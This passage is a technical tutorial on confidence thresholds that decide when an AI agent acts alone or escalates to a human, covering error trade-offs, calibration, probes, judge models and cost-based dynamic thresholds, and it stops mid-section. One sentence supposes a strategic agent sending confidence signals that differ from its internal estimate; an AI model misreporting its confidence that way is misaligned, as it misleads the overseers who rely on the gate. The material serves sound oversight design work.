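# When a learned agent should act: confidence thresholds that change with context

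## What a decision gate does and the two errors it makes

A decision gate is a rule that determines whether an automated system acts on its own decision. The gate compares a score, which estimates how likely the decision is to be right, with a threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system acts. If the score is below it, the system may abstain (give no answer) or defer (pass the case to another decider). Deferring to a human or a stronger model is called escalation. Engineers use gates when a learned system is accurate enough to be useful but still makes enough errors to need oversight.

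The simplest gates use a fixed threshold. A dynamic threshold changes with the case, the stakes, the time or past results, so the same score may be high enough for one action and too low for another.

### Decision, score and threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the parts of a gate as separate objects. A classifier $f$ produces a label for an input $x$. A confidence function $\kappa$ produces a number that ranks the classifier's answers from least to most reliable. A selection function then applies the threshold $\theta$:

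$$g_\theta(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \kappa(x)\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system returns $f(x)$ when $g_\theta(x)=1$ and "don't know" when it is 0.

The same scheme fits agents built on language models. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent predicts what a human would prefer, estimates the probability that its prediction is right, and escalates if the estimate falls below the threshold. An agent with no explicit gate still makes this choice whenever it issues a tool call, because it goes ahead without asking. Some systems score uncertainty instead of confidence, so an action passes when its score is below the threshold. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a large model takes over when the proposal's uncertainty is too high.

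The threshold is separate from the decisions and scores, so an operator can change it without changing them. Language models also seem to keep these parts at least partly separate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied that threshold. The stated threshold and the models' confidence, measured beforehand, independently affected how often they abstained.

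A gate also uses only which side of the cut-off a score falls on. With a cut-off of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same result, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A somewhat inaccurate score can therefore still work if it falls on the correct side of the cut-off.

### Confidence in a decision, trust in an agent

Confidence applies to a single decision, while a trust value estimates from past results how reliable an agent is at a kind of task. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines trust as the share of an agent's past decisions that proved correct, calculated separately for each domain, so a record in coding doesn't count in medicine. For high-stakes gates it uses a cautious lower estimate that penalises short records, so nine correct decisions out of ten give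 a trust value of about 0.60 instead of 0.90.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) models both quantities in one setting. A user can do each task herself or pay a smaller price to delegate it to an AI agent, which may fail. Before each task, the agent signals whether it is confident. The user also forms a belief about the agent's ability and honesty, called its reputation, and updates it after every result. She needs this belief because a strategic agent's signal may not match its internal estimate.

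The vocabulary varies between papers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "reputation" for the track record and "trust" for the threshold a delegator sets. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) computes trust from counts of past outcomes and uses "confidence" to mean certainty about that trust value.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false acceptance is a wrong decision that the gate lets through, and a false rejection is a right decision that it holds back. The false acceptance rate is false acceptances as a share of all wrong decisions, and the false rejection rate is false rejections as a share of all right decisions. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective accuracy is the share of those cases in which its decision is right.

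Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day. Its confidence is 0.98 on 600 of them, 0.90 on 250 and 0.60 on 150. The scores are calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 0.90 confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time. So 12 decisions in the top group are wrong, 25 in the middle group and 60 in the bottom group, which makes 97 wrong and 903 right in total.

| Threshold | Acts on | Wrong, let through | Right, held back | False acceptance | False rejection | Selective accuracy |
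|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 97 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90.3% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 37 | 90 | 38% | 10% | 95.6% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 315 | 12% | 35% | 98.0% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 903 | 0% | 100% | none |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 stops 25 wrong decisions but holds back another 225 right ones, nine for each wrong decision it stops. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Selective accuracy rises from 95.6% to 98.0%, but it doesn't count the 225 right decisions held back, so on its own it makes the change look like it has no downside.

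A trust value could not do this sorting. If all 1,000 requests are the same kind of task, the agent's trust value after the first day is about 0.90 for each of them. A gate that used only this value would let all 97 errors through at a threshold of 0.80 and block every request at 0.95.

In practice, a high threshold can make an agent act alone much less often while preventing very few errors. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that made 251 decisions alone at a threshold of 0.5, of which 250 were valid. At 0.95, its coverage was 0.439, down from 0.691. Each threshold had its own run, so the figures describe different sequences of actions, but the run at 0.5 had only one invalid decision that a stricter threshold could have prevented.

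Looking at only one of the two rates can mislead. Heeger's university lecture *Signal Detection Theory* describes a commission that reviewed 10,000 medical cases in Boston and found 100 that doctors had handled very badly. Only 20 of those 100 led to a lawsuit, and Ralph Nader and others concluded that patients sue too rarely. That conclusion ignores the other 9,900 cases, which may have led to thousands of unjustified suits or none. Similarly, a gate that stops 88% of wrong decisions may do so only because it stops nearly every decision.

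Computer security papers often call a blocked harmless action a "false positive", because their detectors look for attacks and a "positive" is an alarm. For a decision gate, this error is a false rejection. Letting an attack through, which security papers call a "false negative", is a false acceptance.

Many machine-learning papers give neither error rate and report coverage $c$ and selective accuracy $s$ instead. If they also give the accuracy $a$ over all cases, both rates follow:

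$$\text{false acceptance}=\frac{c(1-s)}{1-a},\qquad \text{false rejection}=1-\frac{cs}{a}.$$

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) gives such figures for a small decider that learned to copy a teacher's moves in a game. At a threshold of 0.9, the decider would act alone on 90.8% of 30,385 held-out game states. It agrees with the teacher on 98.4% of those, compared with 96.1% of all states. If a disagreement counts as an error, the false rejection rate is about 7% and the false acceptance rate is about 37%. More than a third of the decider's disagreements therefore occur at a confidence of 0.9 or higher, despite the 98.4% agreement in that range. These are offline comparisons with the teacher, and results in live play could differ.

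### Why only a better score reduces both errors

Signal detection theory, a general account of decisions on noisy evidence, explains the trade-off between the two errors. Heeger's example is a radiologist who looks for tumours in scans. Scans with a tumour tend to make a stronger impression than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap. The radiologist has to choose a criterion, which is how strong the impression must be to report a tumour. A low criterion catches almost every tumour but sends some healthy people to surgery. Raising it spares more of them but misses more tumours. No criterion avoids both errors unless the ranges stop overlapping. More information, such as a second type of scan, reduces the overlap.

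The theory measures that separation with $d'$, the distance between the two distributions divided by their spread. It does not depend on the criterion. The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other scores 98% and 50%. Both have a $d'$ of about 2.0, so they remember equally well. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, because the second accepts weaker evidence.

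For a gate, right decisions correspond to old faces and wrong decisions to new ones. The counterpart of $d'$ is discrimination, which is how well a score ranks right decisions above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while keeping the network and its answers fixed. One score was the network's highest output value. The other measured how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When the system answered 60% of cases, they found that 10% of its answers were wrong with the first score and more than 20% with the second. At equal coverage, each wrong answer that the better score excludes is replaced by a right one, so both error rates fall.

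Suppose that, among the 1,000 requests, an extra check splits the 250 middle cases into 200 at confidence 0.99 and 50 at 0.54, and the 150 doubtful cases into 50 at 0.96 and 100 at 0.42. The agent's decisions don't change, so 97 are still wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent now acts on 850 requests, gets 16 of them wrong, and holds back 69 right decisions. When it acted on 850 requests using the old score, it got 37 wrong and held back 90 right decisions. False acceptance therefore drops from 38% to 16%, and false rejection from 10% to 8%.

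### Reading an error trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the false rejection rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. In the original example, the curve runs from the top left (0%, 100%) through (12%, 35%) and (38%, 10%) to the bottom right (100%, 0%). Changing the threshold moves the gate along the curve. A better score produces a different curve, closer to the bottom-left corner where both errors are zero. A score that ranked cases at random would give a straight line between the two ends. For example, acting on 60% of requests would let through 60% of the wrong decisions and hold back 40% of the right ones. If two curves cross, the better score depends on which error the operator most needs to keep low.

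Martin, Doddington and colleagues, in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, made this kind of plot their standard for speaker recognition, where a system accepts or rejects a claimed voice. They stretch both axes so that the curves of good systems do not bunch up in a corner. If the scores of true and false speakers each follow a normal distribution, the curve becomes a straight line. A circle on the curve marks where a weighted average of the two error rates is lowest. In one plot, a missed speaker counts ten times as much as a false alarm. A star marks the operating point that the system's builders chose. The closer the star is to the circle, the better they set the threshold. A gate with a dynamic threshold needs several stars and, strictly speaking, several curves, since high-stakes cases may be harder to score than routine ones.

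Machine-learning papers more often plot the error rate among accepted cases against coverage. For the 1,000 requests, that rate is 2.0% at 60% coverage, 4.4% at 85% and 9.7% at full coverage. The area under this curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* reports an AURC of 0.019 for its agent and 0.145 for random escalation. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), uses the same abbreviation for the area under a curve of *accuracy*, where higher is better. Both areas average over many thresholds that nobody would choose.

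### A short history

Wixted traces signal detection theory back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated a person's sense of weight as a noisy measurement. Its modern form emerged in the early 1950s from statistics and psychophysics. The same problem soon arose in machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Casey and Nagy (1966) reported both rates, with 1% errors and 7% rejects on new data. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the error and reject rates, and the option to decline became known as the reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. The user of their method sets a maximum error rate, and the method finds a threshold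 that keeps errors within it with high probability. On ImageNet, it accepted almost 60% of cases and guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the correct label would be missing from the network's five best guesses in at most 2% of those cases.

### What can make a threshold dynamic

The stakes are the most obvious reason to move a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* derives it from the human's time and the damage of a wrong action, so a more damaging mistake calls for a higher threshold. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, an agent with an excellent general record can still fall short of what a high-stakes task requires.

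The kind of action matters even when the costs are equal, because a score can be more reliable for some kinds than for others. A single threshold assumes, as Hendrickx and colleagues put it, that confidence is equally calibrated and accurate everywhere. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Setting more thresholds takes more data. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps one fixed threshold per task, partly because a varying one would typically require training a separate controller, but acknowledges that a search can tolerate more uncertainty than a final answer. The adaptive version it sketches lowers the threshold to be more cautious, which is the reverse of the convention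 in the table above.

Time can shift a threshold because a deadline may leave no time for a slower second opinion, and there may be fewer chances to repair a mistake made late in a task. People adjust in this way too. Wixted lists the speed-accuracy tradeoff among the influences on a human criterion, along with instructions and incentives.

Past results are the remaining reason. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often language-model agents spent resources to check a teammate's work. Once the teammate had proved reliable, the more capable models checked roughly 60–85% less than copies of themselves without memory, while smaller models hardly adjusted. After a failure, checking declined only slowly, and clustered failures did more lasting damage than the same number spread out. Agents that kept verifying everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through trusting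 a partner too much.

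## Choosing a confidence score and checking it

A confidence score may rank cases badly (poor discrimination), or its values may not match how often the agent is right (poor calibration). A builder can often correct the values afterwards but not the ranking, so the two faults need separate measures.

### Measuring the ranking and the scale

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A random score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The 1,000 requests from the earlier example split as follows:

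| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 588 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 225 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 90 | 60 |

Each right decision in the top group outranks the 85 wrong ones below it and ties with the 12 in its own group. A tie counts as half a win, so each has 91 wins out of 97. Each right decision in the middle group has 72.5 wins, and each one in the bottom group has 30. Adding these up over all the right decisions gives 72,520.5 wins in 87,591 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83.

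The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share that are right, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\bigr|.$$

The example scores are calibrated, so their ECE is zero. Suppose the agent instead reports 0.96 for the middle group, where it is still right 90% of the time. The order of the groups is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.83. ECE rises only to 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, which would be a very good result in most published comparisons. But a gate set at 0.95 acts on 850 requests instead of 600 and lets through 37 errors instead of 12, which raises false acceptance from 12% to 38%.

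If the threshold were fixed, the operator could correct the problem by setting it to 0.97. A threshold that changes with the stakes has no such simple fix, because the gate will wrongly act on the middle group whenever the threshold falls between 0.90 and 0.96.

ECE can also miss a fault because errors within a bin can cancel out. With ten equal bins, all scores from 0.9 to 1 fall into the same bin. If the agent reports 0.955 for the top group and 0.96 for the middle one, the mean confidence in that bin equals its accuracy, so ECE is zero even though the two groups are in the wrong order.

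The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), responds to both kinds of fault. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use a standard way to split it:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies from bin to bin, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

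A real model can do badly on calibration and fairly well on discrimination. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It stated a probability for each and then tried to solve them. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, the results were:

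| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The ECE is very poor at 0.513, but the AUROC is 0.714. A gate at 0.80 would have selected nine problems. The model solved three of them, although its stated probabilities implied seven or eight. That is still a much higher success rate than its overall 10%. The ranking result is tentative because the model solved only nine problems overall, some of them closely related.

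### Five kinds of score

| Score | Extra cost per decision | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few words of output | Text output |
| Agreement among samples | Often 10–20 times one answer | Text output |
| Probe | Very little, after training on labelled cases | Internal activations |
| Judge model | At least one more model call | Text output |

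Access to the model's internals often determines which confidence score can be used. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 confidence methods, 16 of which needed data from inside the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services often withhold even token probabilities.

**Token probability.** A language model writes in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. A common score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer's $m$ tokens, $(p_1p_2\cdots p_m)^{1/m}$, which avoids penalising long answers. A variant called P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false.

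Token probabilities measure how expected a piece of text is, which depends on what comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read its probability. Across five open models and four question sets, the average AUROC was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 under the prompt that had produced the answer. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. The mean token score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen under one prompt would not suit the other. The sensible choice for a gate is the prompt that produced the decision.

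To get **stated confidence**, the builder asks the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but quality varies widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

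Many models also report confidence only near the top of the scale, so a threshold does little to separate their answers. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence scores were more spread out.

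A model's confidence score also depends on how it is asked for. Ghosh and colleagues had small Qwen2.5 models express confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The three measures barely agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. Models gave a confidence of 90 or higher in 87% of their numerical replies, yet passed on more than a quarter of those same questions when a wrong answer lost points. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer shown as their own than in one shown as the user's, and recommends presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a rating.

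**Agreement among samples** can serve as a confidence score. The system answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. For free text, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Both methods can miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 students drew 50 samples per question from models in the older gpt-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was right in 52% of those, only slightly better than its overall accuracy of 48%. A gate at 80% agreement would accept about 71% of the wrong answers and reject about 17% of the correct ones. Samples from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed less often, but the model was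 slightly more accurate. Agreement predicted correctness better on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and samples are less likely to match by chance.

A **probe** is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. To train one, a builder records activations on many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the classifier to those labels. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses activations from the last token of the question, so a gate could hand off a case before the model generates an answer.

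Probes can learn shortcuts that work only on their training data, such as the length of an answer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained a conventional probe for the small model Gemma-2-2b on one set of trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.769 on new questions from that set, but 0.654 and 0.541 on two other sets. They also added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so answer length alone could no longer help. The new probe scored 0.759 on the original set, and 0.745 and 0.653 on the others. But for a Qwen model, both probes stayed below 0.6 on the hardest set.

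A **judge model** is a second model that reads the decision and rates it or gives a verdict. It may catch errors the first model misses, but only if the two make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 essay ratings that a judge called Jev Choice got wrong with confidence between 0.89 and 0.95. Three language-model judges repeated its wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, when about 18 would be expected if their errors were independent. A judge's confidence may also do little to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Gemma's confidence averaged 0.979 when it correctly chose the more relevant of two texts and 0.964 when it chose wrongly.

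### Comparing scores on the same cases

Ghosh and colleagues compared three of these scores on 842 questions, after calibrating them:

| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the scores by ECE exactly reverses their ranking by resolution. Stated confidence has the lowest ECE because it stays close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much like a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never rose above 0.50 after calibration, so a gate with a higher threshold would never act. Agreement gave the best Brier score but took about ten times as much compute. The probe did nearly as well, although it was trained to predict whether the model's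 samples would agree, not whether its answer was right.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely judges' confidence in their verdicts matched their accuracy. For a Llama 70B judge on tasks with objectively correct answers, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 for stated confidence, 0.208 for agreement among ten samples and 0.025 for a probe. The probe needed about a tenth of the computation that sampling did. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.045 against 0.067). The judge was usually right there, so its stated confidence, which is normally too high, happened to be close to its accuracy.

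These results favour a probe when the builder has access to activations and labelled cases from the intended task. If the builder has access only to text, agreement is worth trying when the decision justifies the cost. Neither study tested the largest commercial models, so a builder still has to compare candidate scores on cases from the system where the chosen score will be used.

### Repairing the scale

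Recalibration replaces each reported score with a better estimate of how often decisions at that score are right. It needs labelled cases that the builder did not use to train the model or the score. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace such methods to work by Platt in 1999 and by Zadrozny and Elkan in 2002. They caution that calibrating each step of a task does not calibrate confidence in the whole task.

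Temperature scaling adjusts all scores with a single number, $T$. For a single confidence $p$, it works as follows:

1. Convert $p$ to log-odds, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
2. Divide $z$ by $T$. A value above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes it away.
3. Convert the result back to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$.
4. Choose the $T$ that makes the outcomes of the labelled cases most probable.

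In the faulty version of the running example, the agent reports 0.98, 0.96 and 0.60 for groups that are right 98%, 90% and 60% of the time. The best $T$ is about 1.15, which changes the scores to 0.97, 0.94 and 0.59. With a gate at 0.95, the agent again acts only on the top group and makes 12 errors. The middle group's score is still 0.04 too high, because a single $T$ can't correct one group without changing the others. With a gate at 0.93, the agent would act on that group too.

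Isotonic regression is more flexible. It assumes only that accuracy should not fall as the score rises:

1. Sort the labelled cases by score and group equal or similar scores.
2. Calculate the share of right decisions in each group.
3. If a group has a lower share than the group below it, merge the two and use their combined share.
4. Repeat until the shares never fall, then use them as the new scores.

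In the running example, this restores 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60 exactly. For the conjectures, the model's solve rate falls only between the top two bands, from 38% to zero. Merging those bands gives three successes in nine problems. The new scores are about 0.05, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.33, so a gate at 0.5 would hold back every problem. One unsolved problem changed the top score, which shows why isotonic regression needs plenty of labelled cases.

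Neither method can fix a score that ranks cases badly. Temperature scaling of a single confidence preserves the order of all cases. When a classifier chooses among several answers, temperature scaling can reorder a few cases, because the highest probability also depends on the other answers, but it adds no evidence about which decisions are right. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, although it can create ties. In the conjecture data, the merge raises the AUROC calculated from the bands from 0.723 to 0.725. Apart from such small changes, recalibration changes the confidence value attached to each point on the error trade-off curve but not the curve itself. Kim and Kang found a large improvement, from 0.568 to 0.757, by measuring the score differently. They also found that a recalibration fitted under one prompt did not work under another.

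### When the inference settings change

Conformal prediction is a form of calibration that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a formal guarantee that the set will contain the right answer at least a chosen fraction of the time, such as 90%. A gate can act when the set has one member and defer otherwise.

In a common version, the builder takes $n$ labelled cases and calculates a misfit for each, equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The builder then sorts the misfits from smallest to largest and sets the cut-off $q$ to the one in position $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$, which is the 90th if there are 99 cases. For a new case, the set includes every answer with a misfit of $q$ or less.

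The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so accuracy may be lower than 90% among the cases on which the gate acts. It also requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the statistics. A change in the questions or in how the model runs can break that condition.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested the second possibility on four datasets and eight models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They kept the models' training and the questions the same and varied two settings that operators often change. They tested three levels of quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory, and four values of the inference temperature, which divides the model's raw outputs as $T$ does above.

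The target was 90%. With 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5 in use, the share of sets that contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models, was:

| Dataset | Same settings for calibration | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

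On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, the average stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models still fell below the target under the worst mismatch.

For example, suppose a model at temperature 1 gives 0.70 to a wrong answer, 0.20 to the right one and 0.10 to a third, and the set includes every answer with at least 0.15. The set has two members, so the gate defers. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the set contains only the wrong answer and the gate acts on it. The audit found the same shrinkage, with no gain in the models' knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, sets averaged 6.2 to 7.8 answers with matching settings and only 2.3 to 3.0 in the worst mismatch.

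The size and even the direction of the effect were hard to predict. On DBPedia-14, changing the settings raised the figure for one Qwen model from 91% to 95% on average, but lowered it for another from 90% to 80%. Pooling calibration cases from all twelve combinations of settings did not solve the problem, and the figure reached only 69% on MMLU-Pro. Using the most cautious of the twelve cut-offs restored the target almost everywhere but made the sets larger, so a gate would defer more often.

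The audit covered small models and tasks with a fixed list of answers, so its figures may not apply to larger models or open-ended actions. The weakness it found is more general, because any gate that uses token probabilities depends on the settings that produced them. An operator who changes the prompt, temperature or quantization should recheck the calibration before relying on the old thresholds. If the settings vary between requests, the operator should check each combination or use one threshold high enough to be safe for all of them.

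## Setting the threshold from costs and letting it vary with the case

With a calibrated score, an operator can calculate the threshold from the harm a wrong action would cause and the burden of a review. If these differ between requests, the threshold should differ too.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a wrong action costs $c_w$, a review costs $c_l$ and a right action costs nothing. If the agent's decision is right with probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$. Acting is at least as cheap as a review when

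$$(1-p)\,c_w\le c_l,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge\tau^*=1-\frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If an error is as bad as 4 reviews, the threshold is 0.75. At 20 reviews it is 0.95, and at 100 it is 0.99. An operator who has picked 0.95 by feel is therefore treating one error as equal to 20 reviews.

Chow's rule of 1970 is the same rule in other units. A wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs $c$, and the classifier rejects when its highest class probability is $1-c$ or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains that most studies assume $c$ is below 0.5, so that the classifier rejects any answer that is more likely to be wrong than right. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, the agent should act on some decisions that are probably wrong.

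The table prices the 1,000 requests from the running example, with a review costing 1.

| Threshold | Errors | Reviews | Total if an error costs 20 | Total if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97 | 0 | 1,940 | 388 |
| 0.80 | 37 | 150 | 890 | 298 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 400 | 640 | 448 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For an error cost of 20, the rule gives a threshold of 0.95, the row with the lowest total cost. For an error cost of 4, it gives 0.75, which has the same effect as 0.80 because no request scores between the two. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 adds ten reviews for each error it prevents, which is worthwhile at an error cost of 20 but not at 4.

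The rule depends on calibration. *Act or Escalate?* proves that if an agent reports $p+\mu$ instead of $p$, a gate set at $\tau^*$ behaves like one set at $\tau^*-\mu$. If the agent overstates every probability by 0.05, a gate at 0.95 lets the middle group through and the day costs 890 instead of 640. If it understates them by 0.05, even the top group falls below the gate, so all 1,000 cases go to review and the day costs 1,000.

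Overconfidence distorts high thresholds the most. With the same overstatement of 0.05, a threshold of 0.75 works like 0.70, as if an error were 3.3 times as bad as a review instead of 4 times. A threshold of 0.99 works like 0.94, as if an error were 17 times as bad as a review instead of 100 times. Overconfidence therefore shrinks the differences in stakes that a dynamic threshold should reflect. If the bias is the same everywhere, the operator can add $\mu$ to every threshold. If it varies by type of decision, each type needs its own correction, which is one reason for the separate class thresholds in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*.

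The derivation also assumes that both costs are known and that the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who misses errors makes review less valuable, which lowers the threshold.

### Different stakes on the same day

Now suppose half the requests in each confidence group are high-stakes, where each error costs 20, and half are low-stakes, where each error costs 4.

| Threshold | Errors | Reviews | Damage from errors | Total cost |
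|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for all | 37 | 150 | 444 | 594 |
| 0.95 for all | 12 | 400 | 144 | 544 |
| 0.95 for high stakes, 0.75 for low | 24.5 | 275 | 194 | 469 |

The best single threshold costs 544. Matching the threshold to the stakes reduces the cost to 469 but doubles the number of errors, so an operator who watched only the error count would undo the change even though it saves money. False acceptance rises from 12% to 25%, while false rejection falls from 35% to 22%. The extra errors are all low-stakes and add 50 to the damage, but the agent needs 125 fewer reviews.

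With a wider gap in stakes, total damage can fall even as the number of errors rises. Suppose a high-stakes error does 100 units of damage. A single threshold of 0.95 for all requests lets through 12 errors, which do 624 units of damage in total. A threshold of 0.99 for high-stakes requests and 0.75 for low-stakes ones lets through 18.5 errors, but all are low-stakes and together they do 74 units of damage.

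To use such thresholds, the operator needs a cost for each kind of action. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, work this out for voice assistants that can ask the user a question before acting. A right action gains $G$, a wrong one costs $C$, and a question costs $\kappa$. If the question always settles the matter, the assistant should act when

$$p\ge 1-\frac{\kappa}{G+C}.$$

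This is the cost rule with $c_w=G+C$, since a wrong action also forfeits the gain. With $G=1$ and $\kappa=0.3$, a reversible action with $C=1$ needs a probability of at least 0.85 of being right, and an irreversible one with $C=10$ needs at least 0.97. The same evidence can therefore be enough to read out the weather but not to place an order. If a question resolves the uncertainty only 80% of the time and staying silent has no penalty, the two thresholds fall to 0.75 and 0.95.

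The probability in this formula covers every condition the action depends on. A voice command is safe to follow only if the assistant heard the words correctly, the speaker was talking to it, and the speaker had the right to give that command. If each of these has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the joint probability is 0.86, which is too low for any action with $C$ above about 1.1. Even if they aren't independent, the joint probability can't exceed the lowest of the three, so a nearly perfect transcript isn't enough reason to act if the speaker was probably talking to someone else.

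On recorded audio, Latif and colleagues found that an explicit gate cut the share of such side talk that the assistant acted on from 41% to 7–10%. The assistant still served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming users answered its questions successfully. Serious errors were five times as common when the gate did not have the action's risk as an input.

### Separate cut-offs for acting, asking and refusing

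A gate with three possible responses needs two cut-offs, and both depend on what could be wrong. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built such a gate for robots that take spoken-style instructions through a language model. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the operator gives each response a cost in each condition:

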